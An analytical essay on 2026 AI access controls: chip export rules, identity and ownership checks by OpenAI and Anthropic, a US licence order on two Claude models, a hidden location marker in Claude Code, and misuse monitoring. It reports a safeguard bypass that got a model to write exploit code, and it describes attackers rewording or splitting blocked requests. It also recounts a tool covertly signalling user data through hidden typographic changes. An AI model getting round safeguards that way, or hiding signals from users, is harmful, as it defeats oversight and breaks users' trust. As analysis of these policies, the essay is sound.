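Neither government can easily refuse, because the bureau warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Some of the monitoring has already passed to them. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that a week before the rule took effect, Malaysia was considering a law to let officials monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. On November 24 the United States blacklisted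 Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities. Megaspeed had denied wrongdoing. Malaysia then told its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

### Earlier attempts to divide up the buyers

The Biden administration had tried to settle the same question for the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier contained Macau and countries under arms embargoes. Every other country was in the middle tier and received a national quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie estimated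 to be 50,000 chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

Malaysia, Singapore and Poland were all in that middle tier. Under the November 2026 rule, Poland needs no licence as a destination, while the five named countries do. The rule treats fewer countries as suspect, and its stated reason, diversion, is more specific than not being one of 18 allies. But the quota gave middle-tier countries some ability to plan, whereas a case-by-case licence does not guarantee a Malaysian buyer any number of chips.

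The Diffusion Rule never came into use. Morrison Foerster recall that industry and American allies protested against it, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule formally rescinds it. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, dropping the Diffusion Rule created an opening for advanced chips to reach Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on those shipments, but the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

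In January 2026, the government made it easier for some Chinese companies to buy chips directly. It began considering licences case by case for Nvidia's H200 and similar products, which are powerful but no longer the best available. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-center contractor Introl, reports an upper limit of 21,000 TPP per chip and a limit on memory speed. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The terms in the Federal Register (2026) also require the Chinese buyer to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

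A Chinese company that gets a licence must therefore police its own users on behalf of a government that regards it as a risk. The company gets chips in return, but even a Malaysian data center with no Chinese customers must investigate who owns its clients to show that the restriction doesn't apply to it.

### Early effects

Chinese labs could lose substantial computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that chips rented abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026, and she puts about two-thirds of the rental demand in Southeast Asia. On those figures, rentals there supply roughly 15 percent of the country's total. Labs will keep some of that access through licences or the recommender exception. The leading domestic replacements, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform about 55 to 75 percent below an H100. Garcia Herrero expects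 the outcome to depend partly on trade talks between the US and Chinese governments before their truce ends on January 10.

It is harder to establish how much of the region's business is at risk, because nobody publishes a list of tenants. She estimates that 32 percent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. The most exposed owners are large. Bridge and DayOne, two operators tied mainly to ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the ten largest operators, and American private-equity firms own four of those ten.

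Smaller cloud firms are more vulnerable to delay, though the evidence so far comes largely from unnamed people in the industry. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) quotes one as saying that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. If so, local providers with no Chinese customers are waiting too. The article also describes a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients. Its lenders delayed extending its loans, citing due diligence. Banks treated money-transfer firms in much the same way when checking them became too much trouble.

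The rule is not the only cause of the financing shortage. On November 13, three days before the bureau released it, bankers were already reporting that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Investigations into chip smuggling had unsettled lenders before then. Since the rule came out, investors have become more selective rather than leaving, according to a property consultant quoted by Mustaffa, and projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply are having the most difficulty. Data centers with established clients in social media and online shopping may do fairly well. If Chinese tenants leave, Garcia Herrero suggests watching whether the big American cloud companies take over their space.

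## Identity and ownership checks on users of OpenAI and Anthropic models

A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia can still try to pay to use another company's model. Whether it succeeds depends largely on the model's developer. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own customers, within whatever limits governments set, and both now ask some of them to prove who they are. Neither has published an exemption for small customers, so these checks can apply to students and freelancers who use far too little compute for the chip rules to affect them directly.

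### OpenAI's organization verification

OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025 for developers who use its API. It controls access to particular models and features rather than to the whole service. Under the current terms, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer signs in to the account that OpenAI has asked to verify.
2. For a business check, the developer gives the organization's legal name, address, activities and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the organization for risk.
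3. For an identity check, one person photographs an original government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie.
4. OpenAI approves the application, declines it or asks for more information.

Some products require only one of the two checks. A company buying advertisements, for instance, has to pass the business check, but no individual has to verify their identity.

The ID must come from a country that OpenAI supports. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories*, the list for its API, omits China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Venezuela. It includes Haiti and Lebanon, which were both on the US arms-embargo list in January 2025, so OpenAI hasn't simply copied the group of countries that the chip rules treat as suspect. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a Russian engineer in Berlin could probably verify with her German permit even if OpenAI rejected her passport.

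OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. This limit hardly matters to a firm with 200 employees, any of whom might complete the verification, but a freelancer who runs two small products under separate accounts can verify only one of those accounts.

OpenAI does not manually override a failed check or give further details of the decision, and only some applicants get a second try or an appeal. Some developers have complained that the process expired or failed to recognize them after they had paid for credits. Customers who fail keep their existing access, but they usually have to go without the newer models. This is a serious problem for a start-up whose rivals have those models, but it matters little to someone who only needs an older one.

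### Anthropic's checks on accounts

Anthropic's customers can lose more. The company began asking for identity documents in April 2026, and according to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it may ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures, which together cover almost anything. In June a company spokesperson, Thariq Shihipar, gave a much narrower account, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026). He said the checks applied to a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but not banned, and gave those users a way to keep their accounts. Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures by November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key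 to Claude Access* (2026), so nobody outside the company can say how small the subset is.

Persona, an identity-checking firm in San Francisco, runs the process. Users show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, which software can turn into a face template to match against the ID. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's warning that some jurisdictions may treat such templates as biometric data. Persona keeps the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but promises not to train models on them. Users still have to trust Persona, and The Next Web reports that Discord, a chat service, dropped the firm in 2026 after Discord users objected. Separately, people found about 2,500 accessible files of Persona data on a US government-authorized server, though it is unclear how sensitive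 they were.

Anthropic wrote the checks into a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) and excludes the Team and Enterprise plans and the developer platform, which come under commercial terms. Anthropic published the policy on June 8, several days before the US government barred foreigners from using two models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026). This timing is evidence against Techzine's (2026) suspicion that Anthropic wanted a way to restore those models.

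By November Anthropic was also introducing verification for business customers, in which a representative gives the organization's name, address and registration number, shows an ID and perhaps takes a selfie. One employee can apparently do this for a whole firm, whereas people with their own Pro accounts could each be asked to verify their identity.

Some of the most serious complaints come from Russians living abroad. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. He wrote that Anthropic blocked him as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" but did not say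 which rule he had broken.

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's terms depend on where a user is, where the user's company is registered and who controls that company. They don't mention citizenship, so a Russian working for a New Zealand firm in Auckland is eligible. Some of the banned users may have opened their accounts before they emigrated, which could explain their bans. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's help page, both of which list "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for bans. By November the company had dropped the list and gave only one example, repeated violations of its policies, so customers reading that version wouldn't learn that where they signed up might matter.

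Complaints like these can't show how often a Russian passport leads to a ban, because people whose passports were accepted have little reason to post about it. Reports about Chinese passports are mixed. EconoTimes mentions people who kept their access and one who passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12. If Anthropic automatically rejected everyone with a Chinese passport, the people who kept their access would have lost it too.

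When the checks began, the Shanghai technology reporter Jessie Wu predicted that they would exclude Chinese users without passports and make older accounts valuable. Her first prediction is overstated, since Anthropic accepts national identity cards and driver's licenses from most countries. Her second is plausible, and unauthorized resale of access can now trigger a check. The checks may be harder on an honest emigrant with one passport than on a buyer who can afford to try several resold accounts.

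### A Singapore firm on either side of the 50 percent line

In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organization controlled by an unsupported jurisdiction, such as China, from using Claude, wherever the organization operates. According to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in those regions, but it added this rule because Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, mentions a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

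Suppose a Singapore firm with twenty employees writes hotel-booking software. Everyone works in Singapore, and only the shareholders vary.

| Shareholders | Can the firm use Claude? |
|---|---|
| Shanghai company 60%, local founders 40% | no |
| Two Shanghai companies 30% each, local founders 40% | apparently not, since together they own 60% |
| Shanghai company 50%, local founders 50% | yes, unless the Shanghai company has control by other means |
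| Shanghai company 40%, local founders 60% | yes, with the same exception |
| London company 60%, local founders 40%, and a Shanghai company owns 80% of the London company | probably not |

The last case depends on how one counts indirect ownership. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company 48 percent of the firm (0.8 × 0.6), so the firm passes. But the Shanghai company controls the London one, which controls the firm. Since Anthropic's stated concern is control, the firm would probably fail.

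Anthropic gives several reasons for checking ownership. Chinese law can compel a company to hand over data or cooperate with the intelligence services, even against its managers' wishes. Such a company might build things with Claude that end up serving the military. It might also use distillation, training its own model on Claude's answers, and then compete with American firms and their allies. This last reason is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic benefits from having fewer imitators. It also explains why small firms aren't exempt, since a parent company could collect answers through one or more twenty-person subsidiaries. The drawback is that the hotel-booking firm can't earn an exemption through good conduct, because the rule is based on who owns it.

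The rule affects powerful companies as well as weak ones. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms it might reach, and Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports an Anthropic executive's estimate that the company's lost revenue is in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The same article quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, who thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the relevant groups were already choosing Chinese models. ByteDance and Alibaba train their own models, so they probably suffer less than a small firm that has built its only product on Claude.

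According to Meduza's summary, by November 2026 Anthropic's terms also excluded companies controlled by individuals from an unsupported region and people employed by companies registered there. For example, someone who works in Warsaw for a company registered in Moscow can't use Claude. Russian media reported this as a new ban that month, but Meduza found that Anthropic's list of supported regions hadn't changed since May.

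### Early access to the strongest models

Anthropic has sometimes chosen customers one by one for its most capable models. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in this program, called Project Glasswing.

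One good reason to give the largest companies the model first is that their repairs also reach smaller organizations. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small hospital that runs Windows gets the repair without applying to anyone. Giving the hospital the model would do little good if nobody there can fix Windows. The argument is weaker for an appointment system that a local contractor wrote for the hospital in 2014, since no Glasswing partner has any particular reason to examine it. The hospital could ask a security firm for help, or wait for a model it can buy.

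Independent security researchers also had to wait, but only until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Questions about breaking into software, which security researchers routinely ask, are presumably among the most likely to be diverted. Researchers' best route to fuller access is to prove a legitimate purpose, if the developer has a program for this and they meet its conditions.

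Biologists at eligible organizations can get specialized access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Standard approval lasts a year, and approval for high-risk work lasts about six months. A hospital with a research laboratory might qualify, but its staff would have to keep the paperwork up to date.

### When a university has access but no permission

In *After the Award* (2026), Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, compared this program with others for academic and nonprofit researchers. She collected the public terms of fifteen programs on September 19 and found that ten met her criteria. Six of the ten, run by OpenAI and Anthropic, offered credits, free or discounted seats, or special access. The other four were programs at the University of Toronto, Stanford and a consortium in Connecticut, and a US government pilot that allocates compute.

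Lavinda found only three hidden conditions in the programs' terms, fewer than expected. A hidden condition might be a task that only a university's administrators could complete. Most programs were open about whom they would admit. Five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution, which excluded researchers who didn't belong to one. The terms were vaguer about what happened after an award. Six programs didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what they achieved.

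In eight or nine of the ten programs, she could not establish from the terms that a researcher was free to start work without further action by the university. This count is uncertain because two separate AI-assisted readings of the terms agreed on only half the programs for this question, and most of the cases were only possible obstacles or unclear. Only one reading found a definite obstacle, and only in Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists.

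Lavinda had first-hand experience of an award that gave a scientific team 25 seats at a US university she does not name. The university required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the seats with published literature and public data. The system issued a ticket, but nobody had answered after 18 days or by the time she published.

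Lavinda's explanation of how equal awards become unequal is convincing. A university with an existing contract and a team that reviews software can approve a new tool routinely, while at another the first professor to ask has to find out who can approve it. Anthropic didn't cause the delay, since it had already granted the seats. However, a single request, studied by the person who made it, can't show how common such delays are.

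### Could vetting mean fewer refusals?

The best argument for identity checks is that they could allow filters to be less strict for people with a good reason to ask. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to help a virus avoid the immune system. A filter that checks only the text must treat both people the same way, so it either refuses the researcher or helps the attacker. Claiming to be a scientist proves nothing, because anyone can type that. An attacker can also break a forbidden request into several ordinary-looking questions and combine the answers.

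Wybitul proposes sorting a model's possible answers into categories and setting the credential, if any, that each requires. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, instructions for editing genes require an ID, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Software would compare the category of each answer with the user's credentials. It could then show the answer, withhold it and name the missing credential, or, in doubtful cases, show it but keep a fuller record. He puts the cost of an ID check at under $2 per user. He has not tested the scheme.

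If a developer demanded credentials only for answers it would otherwise refuse, nobody would be worse off. Verified biologists would get more help, and everyone else would get the refusals they get now. This is hard to argue with unless the developer later demands credentials for questions it used to answer freely. Wybitul wants developers to have that option for the most dangerous subjects, because it would make it harder for attackers to split up their requests.

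He estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent that an existing filter wrongly refuses. But that average includes requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. If three virologists had asked 60 of the 85 affected queries in a sample of 10,000, the system would affect much of their work while most other users would hardly notice it. The virologists would have to verify themselves only once if they had the right certificate, but would lose much of the model's value if they didn't.

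Vetting also fits awkwardly with the idea that scrutiny should rise with the capacity to do harm. A trained virologist can do more damage with a good answer than a teenager can, yet vetting gives the virologist more answers. In return, she gives up her anonymity, so investigators could trace a misused answer back to her. Vetting therefore relies on credentials to screen out most attackers and on the fear of being caught to deter the rest.

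Toh and Jain would place whole systems, rather than individual answers, in tiers. They rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of errors in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The tier is the highest of the four ratings:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A homework assistant built on a frontier model would therefore land in tier 3, even if its purpose were harmless. Toh and Jain want an independent body to administer the tiers, because nobody checks developers who rate their own systems and legislation is slow. They admit that restricting frontier models concentrates capability among fewer people, and they count on a broad middle tier and supervised access for vetted researchers to limit the harm. Since tier 3 is for vetted organizations, a researcher without an employer would have to find an organization to sponsor the work.

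An independent body could at least apply the same standard to a Malaysian university and an American one, but it would still have to decide which documents to trust. Some countries issue no equivalent of an American biosafety certificate, and a well-qualified Russian in Auckland could fail the ID check before anyone looked at her qualifications. Wybitul recognizes that relying on certificates could exclude legitimate researchers. He suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, let staff approve these researchers manually. OpenAI does not allow manual overrides of its verification results. Anthropic lets people appeal a ban, but Meduza cites a post on X by a user who appealed after uploading a Russian passport and did not get his account back.

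## Two 2026 measures against foreign users of Claude

Anthropic's terms depend on where customers are and who controls them, not on their citizenship. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government made access to the company's two newest models depend on citizenship. Anthropic had spent that spring secretly checking whether users of its coding tool showed signs of being in China.

### Eighteen days without Fable

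On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

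American export law treats people as foreign unless they are citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve the Brazilian student in Boston, who would have counted as American under the 2024 cloud proposal. It also needed one for its own employees on work visas.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, describes Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Older Claude models kept working, so most of these people lost an improvement rather than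 the whole service.

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, citing the letter, that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Lutnick gave Anthropic no details. The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

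The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and repair it. When the company tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, so China's intelligence services had little need for Fable 5 for this. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

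The rest of the dispute moved quickly:

- On June 15, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).
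- On June 23, a customer sued the government.
- On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.
- On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also offered officials early access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that he set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

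Ordinary programmers bear part of the burden of this settlement. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to specific customers in China, but this one was broader than any before it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had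 not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. When a lawmaker asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

It is doubtful that export law covers an AI model in this way. The law controls "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed to develop, produce or use.

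Even if a model is controlled technology, someone has to export it for export controls to apply. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Claude's users receive only its answers, not its weights. The department also took the position in 2009 that remote use is not an export, and repeated it in 2011 and 2014.

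The government might argue that giving users access to a model amounts to handing it over, because they can copy it through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with much effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat with Claude a controlled release.

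Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority plausible on its face. An answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. This theory supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute.

The customer who sued was Legion, an American company that makes legal software and employs developers in Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because its competitors would not wait for it to catch up. That reason is a little odd because competitors that used Fable 5 had lost it too, though those using another developer's model still had theirs.

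### Nationality as a sign of danger

If officials were worried about the bypass itself, the user's nationality was irrelevant, because an American criminal could type the same prompt. If they were worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, they could have limited the control to the countries covered by one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, which concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. That would have spared users in Canada, Germany and Japan.

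Officials could reply that such a control is easy to get around. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and many Chinese developers used Claude anyway. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this. But an intelligence service that can pose as a Singapore start-up can probably pose as an American one too. Extending the control worldwide therefore adds less protection than it seems to, while covering all of Anthropic's legitimate foreign customers.

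If the order is judged as a filter for dangerous users, its false-positive rate was the share of harmless users who were foreign, and its miss rate was the share of dangerous users who were American or could pass as American. Nobody has published either figure, but the false-positive rate must have been high, because Claude was sold around the world and spies are rare among the users of any country.

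Hoefer gives the case for acting without proof that a model offers attackers something new. A government can't take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strong for weights that anyone can download, but weaker for a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, because the company can end access at any time. Even then, nobody can take back what users have already learned from the model.

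Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, complained to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China. He added that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

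Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the episode proof of an American "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis disputes that it was a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally, and thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern. The order does look more like a rushed decision than a hostile act against Europe, since Americans also lost access to the models.

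By June 26, the government no longer relied only on nationality. About 100 American organizations got Mythos 5 back, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and the exemption let their foreign employees use it. The table shows how the order and the exemption affected four kinds of user.

| User | Allowed under the June 12 order? | First model regained |
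|---|---|---|
| American freelancer | yes | Fable 5, July 1 |
| Brazilian student in Boston on a visa | no | Fable 5, July 1 |
| French engineer at an approved American organization | no | Mythos 5, June 26–30 |
| Glasswing partner abroad | no | Fable 5, July 1 |

The French engineer regained access to a model before the American freelancer did, and hers had fewer safeguards. Her employer's standing with the government had become more important than her nationality. There were good reasons to start with organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But Quartz (2026) reports that on July 9 Mythos 5 was still restricted to a narrow set of American ones, though a Canadian hospital system or power company has much the same need for it.

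The government's limits on OpenAI's next model did not depend on nationality. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first because it had "Mythos-like" capability. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and received the officials' feedback. About 20 partners had the model from June 26 until its public release on July 9.

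Vetting customers by name can be far more precise than barring foreigners, but it excludes almost everyone. An American start-up had no better chance of access than a German one unless it was already a partner that OpenAI wanted to put forward. The government had published no criteria for approval. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan call this an informal licensing system. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and said it should not become the long-term default.

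OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary, and Axios' source says the company was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost its models. Still, refusing would have been risky. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily.

### A hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on the user's computer, where it can read files and carry out commands. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a version released on April 2, 2026 checked for a Chinese time zone, a proxy (a server that relays the user's traffic) with a Chinese address, and links to a Chinese AI lab. It signalled the result to Anthropic through tiny typographic changes in an ordinary-looking line of text sent with the user's requests. Anthropic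 did not mention the check in the release notes and had disguised the code for it. A Reddit user first exposed the check, and an independent developer known as Thereallo published an analysis on June 30.

Thariq Shihipar, who had also spoken for Anthropic about identity checks, called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to prevent unauthorized resale of accounts and protect against distillation, which means training other models on Claude's answers. Many Chinese developers did get access through foreign phone numbers and credit cards, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude without permission.

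A user's time zone is better evidence than a passport for enforcing Anthropic's rules on location, but it is weak evidence of resale or distillation. A lone programmer in Chengdu has the same time zone as a laboratory collecting millions of answers. A time zone check can also flag people who are entitled to use Claude, such as a Chinese student in Melbourne who keeps her laptop on Beijing time. A connection through a Chinese lab's own servers is a much stronger sign of distillation.

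The people who found the marker disagreed about how bad it was. Thereallo (2026) did not consider it malicious and thought it made sense to look for resellers and for traffic linked to Chinese labs, but objected to hiding the signal in what looked like plain English. The Reddit user called the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust", pointing to the tool's broad access to users' machines, and argued that skilled attackers could easily avoid it. If so, the check would have worked best on people who did not know about it.

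Some secrecy is defensible, because a published test is easier to evade. But Anthropic could have told users that Claude Code collected signs of their location without revealing how it did so. Programmers give the tool access to private code on the understanding that they know broadly what it sends back.

Anthropic has not said how many users the marker flagged or what it did with the signal. A flag might have led to a ban, an identity check or closer monitoring, or only been counted. Osawa reports in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in April, shortly after Anthropic announced its new ID policy. Nothing public connects his case to the marker. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026), the company had not published a detailed account of the feature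 by July 7. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a false-positive rate or tell whether a false positive harmed anyone.

### How each measure ended

The export order began as a private letter, but Anthropic announced it within hours and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Customers, lawyers and members of Congress could then criticize its wording. The marker ran for almost three months before the people it flagged could have known about it.

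Neither measure had outside legal review before it took effect. Afterward, Legion could take the government to court, and lawmakers could question Kessler in public. Someone who lost an account because of the marker could have appealed to Anthropic, but could not have disputed what the marker indicated without knowing about it.

The order certainly affected far more innocent people than the marker did. Everyone who used Fable 5 lost access to it, and almost none of them can have worked for a foreign intelligence service. But they knew what they had lost, and they got it back in less than three weeks. The marker may have harmed nobody, or it may have led to some people losing their accounts permanently.

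Anthropic had the means to negotiate its way out of the order. It sent engineers to meet officials, trained a new filter in about two weeks and offered the government staff and compute. The open letter and the questions from Congress may have helped, but the settlement was between Lutnick and the company. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that business customers had no say in it, although some had built products on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised such customers to work out which of their users and employees were foreign nationals, in case something similar happened again. A large company's personnel department may already have a list, but a small firm would have to ask its staff for proof of nationality.

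Anthropic began removing the marker's code by July 1, after two outsiders took the software apart and other programmers reacted angrily, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026). No government agency or large customer negotiated the removal. Alibaba, which has its own models, banned its staff from using Claude Code. Shihipar said his team had been meaning to remove the marker for a while, so the anger may only have hastened the removal. He added that the team had already put "stronger mitigations" in place, but did not say what they were.

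## Misuse monitoring of model users and the customers who can reduce it

Anthropic's hidden marker checked for a few signs of a user's location. Ordinary misuse monitoring is much broader because it examines what people type and what the model answers. Providers apply it by default, and most individual users cannot decline it. Some business customers can have part of it switched off or keep the records on their own systems. They often have good reasons, but a ten-person firm with the same reasons may have no way to request these arrangements.

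### From a prompt to a ban

Monitoring starts during the conversation. Anthropic runs several "classifiers" alongside the main model, each a version of Claude that checks for one type of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Separate software compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse images. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes similar tools.

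The provider then stores some of the traffic. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days when customers use its strongest models.

Stored traffic lets the provider compare requests over time and between accounts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation might be innocent, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. Stored traffic can also reveal an attacker rewording a blocked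 request hundreds of times until one version gets through, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* explains.

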